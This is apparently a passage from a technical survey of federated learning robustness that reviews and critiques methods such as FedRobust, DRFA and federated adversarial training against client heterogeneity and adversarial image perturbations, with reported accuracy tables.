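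Each client stores one extra number, a threshold β. If a batch's loss is at or above β, the client multiplies its gradient by (1 − a) + a/q, and otherwise by 1 − a. With a = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the factors are 5.5 and 0.5. The client raises β by 4.5 small units after a high loss and lowers it by 0.5 after a low one, so β settles at the level that a tenth of batch losses exceed. The server averages the thresholds along with the models.

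In the three-group example, the worst tenth of the training data is the third group. If we use each group's error rate as its loss, model B has the lower blended loss once a exceeds 0.13, so modest risk aversion is enough to change the choice of model.

Rahimi and Kalogerias tested FedeRage with 30 clients that held at most two classes each. Three clients took part in each round. In the uneven setting, the three clients with the rarest classes seldom did. Test accuracy after 10,000 rounds was as follows:

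| Method | Fashion-MNIST, equal availability | Fashion-MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, equal availability | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 75.1% | 61.8% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| SCAFFOLD | 84.2% | 77.4% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| FedeRage | 84.0% | 84.0% | 57.4% | 56.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, FedeRage worked as intended, matching SCAFFOLD when availability was equal and performing just as well when it was uneven. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because uneven availability barely hurt any method and FedeRage's lead was just as large when availability was equal. The gain must therefore have another cause, perhaps the extra weight on difficult batches.

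The convergence proof covers only convex losses, and the error bound grows by the same factor that multiplies the gradients, (1 − a) + a/q. When this factor is 5.5, restoring the original bound would take about 30 times as many rounds. In practice, FedeRage reached a given accuracy sooner than the other methods, so the bound is probably too pessimistic. Rahimi and Kalogerias did not compare FedeRage with agnostic federated learning or DRFA, and it is unclear which approach protects rare clients best.

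### Noisy and malicious clients

A high loss may mean that training has neglected a client or that the client's labels are wrong. The example Mohri and colleagues use to argue for their objective illustrates the danger of the second case. Two clients with equal amounts of data hold the same single input. Client 1 always labels it 1, and client 2 labels it 0 or 1 with equal probability. Ordinary training gives label 1 a probability of 75%, which leaves client 1 with a loss of 0.288 and client 2 with 0.837. Minimax training lowers that probability to 50%, which gives both clients a loss of 0.693.

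Mohri and colleagues correctly conclude that ordinary training can leave the worst client's loss 0.144 higher than necessary, even with unlimited data. But avoiding this raises client 1's loss by 0.405, because the model now gives client 1's perfectly predictable label a probability of only one half. If client 2's labels reflect real variation between people, the compromise may be fair. If they come from a faulty labelling process, client 2's bad data has prevented the model from learning what client 1's good data could teach it.

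Label noise can also make the minimax objective useless for choosing between models. Suppose each input has two possible labels, and we add a fourth group with random labels to the three-group example. Models A and B will both be wrong on this group half the time, so both will have a worst-case error of 50%, and the objective will no longer give a reason to choose B.

Attackers can exploit the same mechanism. Deng and colleagues mention that a malicious client may send the server a very large fake value for the λ update. In DRFA, it only has to report an enormous loss. The projection then gives it all the weight, and since the server picks clients according to λ, that client alone trains the next global model. In FedAvg, an attacker would have to wait to be selected, and its update would be averaged with those of other clients. Deng and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that keeps λ close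 to a preset mixture. This limits the attacker, but equally limits the weight an honest, neglected client can gain. Favouring high-loss clients can also backfire in federated adversarial training.

### The worst shift in inputs

Reweighting the training phones cannot produce photographs from a camera that none of them has. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, train instead against distortions of the clients' own inputs. They treat an image as a list of numbers x and suppose that each device changes all its images in the same way:

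x → Λx + δ

Here Λ is a matrix and δ is a vector of the same length as x. A change of this form is called an affine shift. It can change an image's white balance, brighten the image by adding the same amount to every pixel, or blur it by mixing neighbouring pixels. The tone curves that phone software applies are not affine, because they change dark and bright pixels in different proportions.

For client k, the worst shift is the one that maximises

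average loss on Λx + δ − c‖Λ − I‖² − c‖δ‖²

where I is the matrix that leaves an image unchanged, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and c sets the price of a large shift. The server wants the w that makes the average of these maxima over all clients as low as possible.

Solving the inner problem fully at every step would be slow on a phone. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' algorithm, FedRobust, each client instead takes a small step up the gradient for Λ and δ and a small step down the gradient for w. After τ of these steps, the server averages the clients' values of w and sends back the average. The shifts Λ and δ stay on the clients and carry over from one round to the next.

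Let ḡ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over a client's images. For small shifts, the worst δ is ḡ/(2c), which raises the penalised loss by ‖ḡ‖²/(4c). Training therefore penalises the model for reacting strongly to any change shared by all of a client's images.

PGD is more flexible, since it can change every image differently. Take two one-pixel images with values 1 and −1, and suppose the loss rises if the first gets brighter or the second gets darker. Adding the same δ to both raises the loss on one and lowers it on the other. PGD would brighten the first and darken the second, but so would multiplying both by a Λ slightly above 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a full Λ has 9.4 million entries and can tailor its changes to each image considerably. This may be why FedRobust also helps against PGD, though every phone has to store and update all of those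 entries.

### What the theory guarantees

Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that FedRobust converges under fairly strong conditions, one of which keeps gradient ascent on the shifts from stalling before it reaches the worst shift. The error bound contains a term for differences between clients, multiplied by (τ − 1)². This term disappears when τ = 1, meaning the server averages after every step. Otherwise it grows with both the size of the shifts and the differences in the data, so training against large shifts may make client drift worse.

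They also connect the penalty to optimal transport, a way to measure the distance between two distributions. Imagine each distribution as a pile of examples, and let the cost of moving an example be half its squared distance. The transport cost is the lowest average cost of turning one pile into the other. If s is an upper limit on the inputs' average squared size in any one direction, then

transport cost of the shift ≤ max(s, 1) × ( ‖Λ − I‖² + ‖δ‖² )

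A small penalty therefore guarantees a small transport cost, but the transport cost can also be small when the penalty is large. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to be 1 or −1, flipping its sign leaves the distribution unchanged, so the transport cost is zero even though Λ is −1 and the penalty ‖Λ − I‖² is 4.

FedRobust's penalty can overstate the transport cost, so its objective is a lower bound on the distributionally robust objective, which penalises transport cost directly. A low value of FedRobust's objective therefore does not show that the distributionally robust objective is low. FedRobust does have a more modest guarantee for affine shifts. If a client has found its worst shift, its loss under any other affine shift is at most the maximised value plus c(‖Λ − I‖² + ‖δ‖²). But gradient steps on a neural network may miss the worst shift, and the guarantee does not cover non-affine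 changes.

### What the CIFAR-10 experiment shows

Reisizadeh and colleagues gave ten clients 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each and applied a different random affine shift to each client's images. They trained three kinds of network with FedRobust, FedAvg and two forms of federated adversarial training, one with a single attack step per batch and one with ten steps of PGD. They tested the models on unaltered images, on images under the worst affine shift an attack could find, and on images altered one by one with PGD.

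Under affine shifts, FedRobust did best in most tests, usually beating both forms of adversarial training, and improved on FedAvg's accuracy by up to 54%. Against PGD attacks, it did almost as well as adversarial training, although it had never trained on individually altered images. It trained four times as fast as ten-step PGD training, which is close to the ratio of their gradient computations. For each step on the model, FedRobust took two steps on the shift, so it needed three computations where ten-step PGD needed eleven.

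These results do not show that differences between clients leave averaged models fragile, or that FedRobust repairs damage caused by those differences. In the FedAvg baseline, the server averaged the parameters after every gradient step, so the clients had no time to drift apart. This is close to training one model centrally on all the data with large batches, though not identical, because the optimiser, Adam, adapts its step sizes to each client's own gradients. A centrally trained network would probably have failed in much the same way, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not include one for comparison.

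The clients were also very similar. The random δ moved a typical pixel by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about one level out of 255, and the random matrix had at most a similar effect. The setup did not include deliberate label skew, and all clients had the same amount of data. Varying the size of the differences between clients would have directly tested whether heterogeneity matters, but the researchers did not do this.

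The shifts used in testing were not much larger overall than those between the training clients. At the usual image size, the random δ had a length of about 0.55, while half the tests limited the attacker's δ to a length of 1. The test shifts were so harmful because of their direction, which the attack chose by following the model's gradients for up to 100 steps. Shifts caused by real cameras are not chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. The tests did not include a new client with its own random shift, so the 54% measures protection against an attacker limited to affine changes and gives little evidence of how well the model would work on a new phone.

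In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Robust Federated Learning* (2020), one referee found it confusing that adversarial training did no better than FedRobust against PGD, even though it prepares a model for exactly this attack. Single-step and ten-step adversarial training also scored about the same, which the referee took as a possible sign that the attack was weak. If so, the three defences might score differently under a stronger one. Other referees objected that ten clients are too few for a method meant for large federations, and that robustness to affine shifts is too limited.

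The experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues shows that one kind of training can protect a model both from shifts that a whole device shares and from small changes to single images, at least at the strengths they tested. This evidence does not justify their conclusion that affine shifts can cover the changes that norm-bounded attacks cause. Defending against either kind of change makes the loss less sensitive to the input, so some overlap in protection is to be expected, whether or not the model is federated.

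### Choosing the worst case in advance

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, train for both the worst mixture of clients and the worst shift in inputs. They point out that agnostic federated learning and DRFA treat each client's examples as representative of its users, even when there are too few for that. Their algorithm, BiDRO-FedAvg, replaces each example with a nearby one chosen to raise the loss, subject to a penalty for the distance moved. The server also shifts weight towards the clients with the highest losses, using DRFA's snapshots. The penalty can be smaller for clients with little data, which allows larger changes to their examples.

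In the version with a fixed radius instead of a charge, the method covers every distribution within a transport distance r of each client's examples, and every mixture of those distributions. If the radius is large enough to include each client's true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the real loss for any mixture of the clients. It can exceed the real loss by at most

L(2r + D)

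where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input, and D is the largest distance between any two clients' distributions. More data allow a smaller r, but D stays the same however much data the clients collect. A developer whose clients differ greatly may therefore get a guarantee that is true but far too pessimistic to be of use. Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated demand in six markets, and their convergence proof requires convex losses, so its value for neural networks is still open.

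All these methods also require the developer to choose in advance which mixtures or shifts to train for. A set that is too narrow may leave out the one that occurs, but widening it sacrifices accuracy to guard against cases that never occur. Reisizadeh and colleagues tried six values of c and kept the one that brought the squared size of the worst shifts closest to 10% of the images' average squared size. This rule is convenient, but it isn't based on how much cameras differ. Data like Kim and colleagues' photographs from nine phones would be a better basis, at least for existing phones.

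## Whether data differences make averaged models easier to fool

FedRobust resisted PGD attacks fairly well, but the experiment did not show whether differences between clients' data make an averaged model easier to fool. People often confuse this question with whether federated models are vulnerable to adversarial examples at all, or whether they are more vulnerable than models trained on the same data in one place.

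### Ordinary training is enough to make a model vulnerable

Federated and centrally trained models are both vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports zero robust accuracy for both under 40-step PGD. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023), a ResNet50 attacked with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 0.40% after central training and 0.02% after FedAvg, with a clean accuracy above 92% in both cases. The federated clients in that experiment held random shares of the data, so heterogeneity cannot be the basic cause of the vulnerability.

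An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can raise the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients of the loss with respect to those values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and ε is usually 8/255. If the absolute gradients average 0.05, the loss can rise by about 4.8, which is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 90% to below 1%. Models trained in the ordinary way can have this weakness whether their data are in one place or spread across clients, because ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered images without directly limiting these gradients.

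Scores this close to zero also hide any effect of heterogeneity. If a model trained on IID data already misclassifies almost every altered image, heterogeneous data cannot make it noticeably worse. The useful comparisons therefore come from adversarially trained models or weaker attacks.

### Federated and central models under the same attack

Li, Gao and Wang also compared adversarially trained models. They divided each dataset at random into 100 equal parts, one per client, and ten clients took part in each round. They attacked with ten-step PGD, using a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet200, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They tested each model after full training, and also stopped other runs early, when the central and federated models had about the same clean accuracy:

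| Network and dataset | Training | Central, clean | Central, robust | Federated, clean | Federated, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Full | 89.5% | 46.1% | 81.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Stopped early | 81.2% | 23.3% | 80.1% | 36.4% |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | Full | 76.8% | 28.9% | 72.9% | 24.4% |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | Stopped early | 73.2% | 20.9% | 72.9% | 25.5% |
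| ResNet50, ImageNet200 | Full | 55.6% | 32.8% | 54.9% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet200 | Stopped early | 50.0% | 31.2% | 50.2% | 38.3% |

From the early-stopped runs, they conclude that a federated model is more robust than an equally accurate central one. But on CIFAR-10, the federated ResNet50 stopped one point short of its final clean accuracy, while the central one stopped eight points short, and further training would have doubled its robust accuracy. The comparison is therefore between a nearly finished model and a half-trained one. No developer would choose to deploy the half-trained model, since more training improved both its clean and robust accuracy.

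Li, Gao and Wang are right that a model with higher clean accuracy has an advantage when robust accuracy is compared. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy adjusts for this without stopping any run early. For the fully trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the ratio is 52% for central training and 48% for federated training. For the small network, the ratios are 38% and 33%. On ImageNet200, however, the federated model has the higher ratio, 75% against 59%, and its clean accuracy almost equals the central model's, so its advantage there doesn't depend on early stopping. That advantage may not come from averaging either, because the federated clients used a learning rate ten times as high and no momentum, and both choices can affect robustness.

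A later comparison favours central training. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tested adversarially trained models on adversarial examples made with other models. Under one of their four attacks, an 11-layer network was 94.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 after central training and 81.6% accurate after federated training with IID data. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the figures were 90.2% and 43.1%, although the two models' accuracies on clean images were less than three points apart.

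Federated models can still be more robust than those that clients train alone. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, no change below a certain size can alter it, whatever attack someone uses. For changes to pixel values, the guaranteed size is

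(σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, it is 0.64. Alfarra and colleagues computed similar guarantees for rotated images. When they divided the data at random among 10 or 20 clients, FedAvg improved certified robustness by more than 20% over local training. With only four clients, each had enough data to train a robust model alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from access to more data, which central training would also provide.

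### Heterogeneity when the attacker holds the model

The clearest test of heterogeneity's effect would change only how the data differ between clients, then attack the resulting global model directly. Three experiments come fairly close to this, and their results conflict.

Zhang and colleagues combined FedAvg with five forms of adversarial training. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy, averaged over four attacks, was 32.0% with IID data and 26.8% with non-IID data. Clean accuracy fell proportionally more, from 58.0% to 46.8%, so the ratio of robust to clean accuracy rose slightly, from 55% to 57%. Across the five methods, this ratio rose in three cases and fell in two, and the largest fall was from 51% to 44%. Non-IID data therefore lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but it did not consistently make the models easier to fool on images they would otherwise have classified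 correctly.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) suggests the opposite. With one class per client, federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of 11%, about the same as guessing. Giving each of the ten clients 5,000 images from a shared, balanced set raised this to 67.4%, close to the 66.2% achieved with IID data, but accuracy under PGD was still only 48%, compared with 77% for IID data. Two inconsistencies weaken this evidence that heterogeneity makes a model easier to fool. The 77% exceeds the same model's clean accuracy, which makes little sense if both figures cover the same images. The model also did worse under a single-step attack than under seven-step PGD, which should be the stronger attack.

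Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found the opposite effect in an experiment with 40 clients. When the clients' data differed more, federated adversarial training produced a model with lower clean accuracy but higher robust accuracy against attacks from other participants. These attacks were direct, since every participant held the same global model.

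A better test would keep the number of clients, the amount of local training and the attack fixed, vary the skew in several steps, and report robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy at each step. Until someone does this, a general claim that heterogeneity raises or lowers vulnerability is premature.

### What makes an attack transfer

Most claims that heterogeneity protects a model concern transfer attacks. Let g be the gradient of the target model's loss with respect to an image, and let θ be the angle between g and the corresponding gradient of the attacker's substitute model. If the attacker moves the image a short distance ε in the direction that looks worst to the substitute, the target's loss rises by about

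ε‖g‖ cos θ

*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) uses this approximation to show that transfer depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. An attacker who has the target model can follow g directly, so cos θ is 1 and the rise is ε‖g‖, which no transferred attack can exceed.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and g has length 10. An attack made on a substitute with a gradient similarity of 0.4 raises the loss by 2, while an attack made on the real model raises it by 5. If heterogeneity lowers the similarity to 0.2, the transferred attack raises the loss by only 1, but the direct attack still raises it by 5. Heterogeneity could also double the length of g, in which case the transferred attack would again raise the loss by 2, and the direct attack would raise it by 10. We therefore cannot tell from transferred attacks alone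 whether a model has become more robust.

Li, Gao and Wang measured how often attacks transfer between ordinary models with similar clean accuracy. Their transfer rate is how often an attack that fools the substitute also fools the target, counting only images that both models classify correctly before the attack.

| Substitute → target | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
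|---|---|---|---|
| Central → central | 91.5% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Central → federated | 71.9% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Federated → central | 97.7% | 71.8% | 86.7% |
| Federated → federated | 99.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% |

Attacks crafted on centrally trained models transferred less well to federated models. But federated models were the easiest to fool when the attacker's substitute model was also federated. The apparent protection therefore comes from a mismatch between training methods, which an attacker can remove by imitating federated training.

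A small group of participants may have enough data to build a substitute model and use it to attack the averaged one. Li, Gao and Wang considered clients that behave honestly during training and later build a substitute from their own data. A centrally trained substitute achieved a transfer rate of 2.5% with one client's data, 58% with data from ten clients and 84% with data from thirty, but only 69% with data from all hundred. They suggest that more data helps at first by making the substitute more accurate, but that the difference between central and federated training then becomes the main obstacle. When they trained the substitute by federated averaging instead, the rate kept rising with more data, to 99%. Dividing the data among the substitute's simulated clients in the same way as among the real ones made no significant difference.

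### Heterogeneity and weaker transfer

To study heterogeneity, Li, Gao and Wang varied how they divided CIFAR-10 and attacked each federated model with examples made on a centrally trained model. The table gives each quantity's rank correlation with the transfer rate, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative value means that transfer weakened as the quantity increased.

| Quantity increased | ResNet50 | Small CNN |
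|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Dirichlet α | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Inequality of client sizes | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Number of clients averaged per round | −0.79 | −0.83 |

Li, Gao and Wang found that heterogeneity weakened the transfer of adversarial examples to ResNet50 on every measure of heterogeneity they used. For the small network, it weakened transfer only when they limited the number of classes per client, and the correlations with α and client size were not significant. Averaging more clients per round weakened transfer to both networks, including under aggregation rules designed to resist malicious updates, so they recommend selecting more clients per round as a defence.

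A mismatch between the substitute and the target could also explain these results. Skewed data may lead FedAvg to a model unlike the one central training produces, which would make a centrally trained model a worse substitute. To rule this out, the researchers would have to attack with substitutes trained by FedAvg on equally skewed data. Their heterogeneity experiments used only centrally trained substitutes, so the lower transfer rates show that attacks using those substitutes work less well, but don't show that the target is harder to fool in general.

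### Why the theorems do not settle it

Li, Gao and Wang support their experiments with a lower bound on cos θ that falls as heterogeneity grows. They measure heterogeneity by how much the lowest achievable average loss rises when clients share a single model instead of having separate ones. They take the smaller bound as evidence that heterogeneity reduces transfer, but the bound can fall from 0.3 to 0.1 while cos θ itself stays at 0.8.

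The theorem also has more serious problems. It covers a simple quadratic model, and its bound rises when more clients take part in each average, whereas the experiments found that transfer falls. The bound also grows without limit as training continues, which is impossible because a cosine never exceeds 1. The error seems to be in a step of the proof that bounds a loss difference from below by the product of the lengths of the two models' parameter vectors. This step fails when the models are nearly identical, because the loss difference is then close to zero and the product is not.

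They also prove that if the predictions of n independently trained models are averaged, the expected squared error on adversarial examples equals a fixed term plus the variance between models divided by n. FedAvg averages parameters, and its clients start each round from the same model, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the same reduction in error from FedAvg.

Xiong and colleagues approach transfer from the clients' side. They consider an attacker A and a victim V that train with FedProx and use their own local models. For an adversarial example x′, they measure transfer by the difference between the two models' losses, and count a smaller difference as stronger transfer. Their derivation leads to

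|ℓ(w_A; x′) − ℓ(w_V; x′)| ≤ ι · η · d · S

Here ι limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, η is the learning rate, and d adds up the differences between the clients' class proportions. S is a sum that grows with the number of local steps and the size of the attacker's gradients. (The theorem as printed has a plus sign before S, but the derivation gives a product.)

The reasoning resembles Zhao and colleagues' bound on weight divergence, with the attacker's and victim's models in place of the averaged and central ones. If one client has 90% cats and 10% dogs and the other has the reverse, d is 1.6. With splits of 60:40 and 50:50, d is 0.2, and the bound is eight times smaller if nothing else changes.

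This is an upper bound, so a larger value allows a larger difference in loss but doesn't prove that one exists. Even a large difference doesn't mean that the attack failed. If an example gives the attacker's model a loss of 3 and the victim's model a loss of 6, the definition counts this as weak transfer although the victim's model does worse. The derivation also assumes that the data in each class has the same distribution on every client, so it leaves out feature shift.

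Most importantly, the theorem compares two local models and does not describe the averaged one. If both clients use the global model that the server broadcasts, their models have identical parameters and the loss difference is zero. Any example that fools the attacker's copy then also fools the victim's, however much the clients' data differ.

### What happens to transferred attacks in practice

Xiong and colleagues' measurements partly fit their theory. Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker's and victim's parameters were further apart. Clients whose class proportions differed more also tended to have larger loss differences, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other.

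But this tendency gave ordinary models no useful protection. Two networks trained with FedProx on CIFAR-10 and SVHN had accuracies below 1% under all four transferred attacks, with both IID and non-IID data. Xiong and colleagues write that attacks tended to be slightly less effective in the non-IID case, but their published results don't show this difference because they give every score only as below 1%.

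Adversarially trained models were actually much weaker with non-IID data. The table gives accuracies under one of the four attacks, and the other three show the same pattern:

| Network and dataset | IID, clean | IID, attacked | Non-IID, clean | Non-IID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 81.6% | 86.1% | 47.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 80.6% | 74.5% | 47.5% |
| VGG11, SVHN | 95.7% | 43.1% | 93.6% | 27.6% |
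| WideResNet, SVHN | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.8% | 23.5% |

With non-IID data, VGG11's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by seven points and its accuracy under attack fell by 34, so the loss of clean accuracy cannot explain most of the drop under attack. These results are the strongest sign of harm from heterogeneity in any of the experiments. However, clients made three local passes per round with non-IID data and only one with IID data, and the extra training may account for part of the drop.

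Xiong and colleagues also propose a defence that places a filter in front of each client's network. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. To weaken the patterns that attacks exploit, it multiplies each strength by a factor that the client learns during adversarial training. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the filter raised accuracy under attack by about five points for VGG11 and by eight to nine for WideResNet. On non-IID SVHN data, the gains were between one and three and a half points. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and rose by 3.0 for WideResNet. All the tests used transferred attacks, so they don't show how well the filter works against an attacker who has the victim's network and filter.

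### Participants may already have the model

Every client that takes part in training receives the global model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that a client that took part only in an earlier round may still have an older copy. In Li, Gao and Wang's experiments, attacks made on copies saved during training transferred to the later model at rates of 90% to 95%.

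Li, Gao and Wang reply that companies such as Google encrypt and package the training software, so an ordinary phone user cannot easily extract the model. This objection is fair for a keyboard app but weaker for a hospital that runs the training on its own computers.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues measured how much participation helps an attacker. They trained models for 40 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data and attacked the models with examples from other participants and from an outsider who had trained a separate model.

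| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack by an outsider | Attack by a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 2% | 0% |
| Federated adversarial training | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| Local training only | 38% | 38% | 33% |
| Personalised models (FedEM) | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Personalised models with adversarial training (pFedDef) | 66% | 62% | 48% |

Federated adversarial training almost completely stopped the outsider, but a participant still reduced accuracy to 30%. The gap was wider for a fake-news detector, whose accuracy stayed at 61% under the outsider's attack but fell to zero under a participant's. A developer who tested only transferred attacks would have concluded that the model was fully robust.

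The last two methods in the table do get some protection from differences between clients. FedEM trains several shared models and lets each client combine them in proportions that suit its data, so a participant no longer has an exact copy of the victim's model. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy under a participant's attack from 13% to 48% but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The benefit depends on clients keeping different models, and an attacker who obtained the victim's combination could attack it directly.

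## How adversarial training on separate devices loses accuracy

Adversarial training is still the main defence against altered inputs, and Xiong and colleagues described its federated form as the state of the art in 2026. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, even when one computer holds all the data. Spreading the training over many clients can further lower accuracy on both altered and unaltered inputs, especially if the clients hold data from different classes.

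### The protocol

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, appear to have been the first to combine adversarial training with federated averaging. The main setting in their protocol is s, the share of each batch that clients turn into adversarial examples. The server does the same as in FedAvg, but each client trains as follows:

1. It takes a batch and runs PGD against its own copy of the model to alter a share s of the examples. It leaves the rest unchanged.
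2. It adds the gradients of the loss on the altered examples to those on the unaltered ones, and uses the sum to update its copy.
3. It repeats this for its remaining batches, attacking the updated copy each time.

With s = 0, this is ordinary FedAvg. With s = 1, every client runs the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on its own data. If PGD takes T steps, each example needs 1 + sT gradient computations on average, or 33 when s = 0.8 and T = 40.

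### From equal clients to real handwriting

Zizzo and colleagues first tried an easy setting. They divided each dataset equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round, and set s to 0.5.

| Dataset | Central, clean | Central, robust | Federated, clean | Federated, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 92.8% | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
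| CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 38.6% | 70.3% | 35.6% |

The losses were modest except on Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy fell by 11 points. Client drift is an unlikely cause of that drop, because clients sent in their parameters after a single batch. The averaging may have mattered more, since each round in effect combined 51 batches of 64 images into one very large batch.

The second experiment used FEMNIST, with 3,500 people as clients and 62 classes. Three clients took part in each of 2,500 rounds, so a typical person's data entered training only about twice. Training failed to converge with s at 0.5 or 1, the usual choices. It worked when clients began with only 10% adversarial examples and switched to a larger share after 200 rounds. Of the shares between 50% and 90% that Zizzo and colleagues tried, 80% gave the best robust accuracy:

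| Training on FEMNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no adversarial examples | 82.6% | 0.0% |
| Federated, 10% then 50% | 74.8% | 27.7% |
| Federated, 10% then 80% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Central adversarial training | 82.1% | 37.2% |

Central training also failed to converge at the usual shares and needed the same gentle start, so federation alone did not cause the instability. The best federated model was ten points less accurate than the central one on clean images but only 3.5 points less accurate under attack. It therefore retained a slightly larger proportion of its clean accuracy under attack (47% against 45%). The comparison is imperfect because the central model used the Adam optimiser and the clients used plain gradient steps.

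The robust accuracy scores are also too high. When Zizzo and colleagues attacked the FEMNIST models with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, every model's robust accuracy fell by 10 to 20%. They had not expected this drop and could not explain it. If they mean percentage points, the best federated model's robust accuracy fell to between 14% and 24%.

Finding a good schedule took many training runs. Waiting 400 rounds before raising the share slowed convergence considerably, and so did larger batches. Zizzo and colleagues point out that a developer often cannot run such a search in a real federation, where there is no pooled data to test settings on.

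A developer can also vary the share of clients that train adversarially. In *RobQFL*, El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 clients and small simulated quantum models. When 20 to 50% of clients used adversarial examples, accuracy under mild attacks rose by about 15 points and clean accuracy fell by less than two. Starting from a normally trained model added another three to five points, which fits with Zizzo and colleagues' gentle start. However, those models trained for 80 rounds in total and the others for only 20.

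### Adversarial examples that drift with the client

Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, separated the effect of federation from that of uneven data by training the same networks centrally, on five clients with IID data, and on five clients that each held mostly its own subset of classes. In the uneven CIFAR-10 split, two classes made up 92% of each client's images. In the uneven split of EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, a client's own classes made up more than 99% of its data. Clients made one local pass per round, and the attack was ten-step PGD.

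| Network and dataset | Training and measure | Central | IID clients | Uneven clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, clean | 88% | 87% | 78.5% |
| | Adversarial, clean | 75% | 74.5% | 67% |
| | Adversarial, robust | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, clean | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| | Adversarial, clean | 75% | 75% | 68.5% |
| | Adversarial, robust | 44% | 44% | 36% |
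| Small CNN, EMNIST | Ordinary, clean | 87% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| | Adversarial, clean | 84.5% | 84% | 84% |
| | Adversarial, robust | 72% | 72% | 58% |

Federated training lost almost no accuracy with IID data, but uneven data lowered robust accuracy by 6 to 14 points. For all three networks, robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion than clean accuracy, most clearly on EMNIST, where clean accuracy did not fall. This is fairly good evidence that label skew can make an adversarially trained model easier to fool, because the number of clients, the local training and the attack stayed the same. However, the evidence covers only one level of skew per dataset.

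Shah and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to extra drift. Each client's adversarial examples depend on its own images and its own copy of the model. As that copy drifts during local training, the examples drift too, and the client trains on inputs that reflect its own bias. Clients that started the round with the same model can end up training against quite different attacks.

To test this, they used singular vector canonical correlation analysis to measure how similarly two clients' networks responded to the same images. A score of 1 means two layers represent the images in the same way. After rounds of 50 local passes, the scores were generally lower for adversarial training than for ordinary training, mainly in the layers near the output. This supports their explanation, but they compared only one pair of clients, and 50 passes allow much more drift than the single pass used for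 the accuracies in the table.

Adversarial training also took longer, about 800 rounds instead of 300 on uneven CIFAR-10 data. More local training did not solve this. With five or 20 passes per round, robust accuracy rose quickly to almost the level reached with one pass, then dropped as training continued.

### FedDynAT: less local training as time goes on

Shah and colleagues' remedy, FedDynAT, starts with many local passes and gradually reduces them. In round t, each client makes about

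E₀ · γ^⌊t/F⌋

passes, where E₀ is the starting number, γ is the factor by which it shrinks and F is the number of rounds between reductions. With E₀ = 50, γ = 0.5 and F = 5, clients make 50 passes in each of the first five rounds, 25 in the next five, and so on. The idea is that early drift does little lasting damage, because earlier research suggests that the adversarial examples made late in training matter most for the final model.

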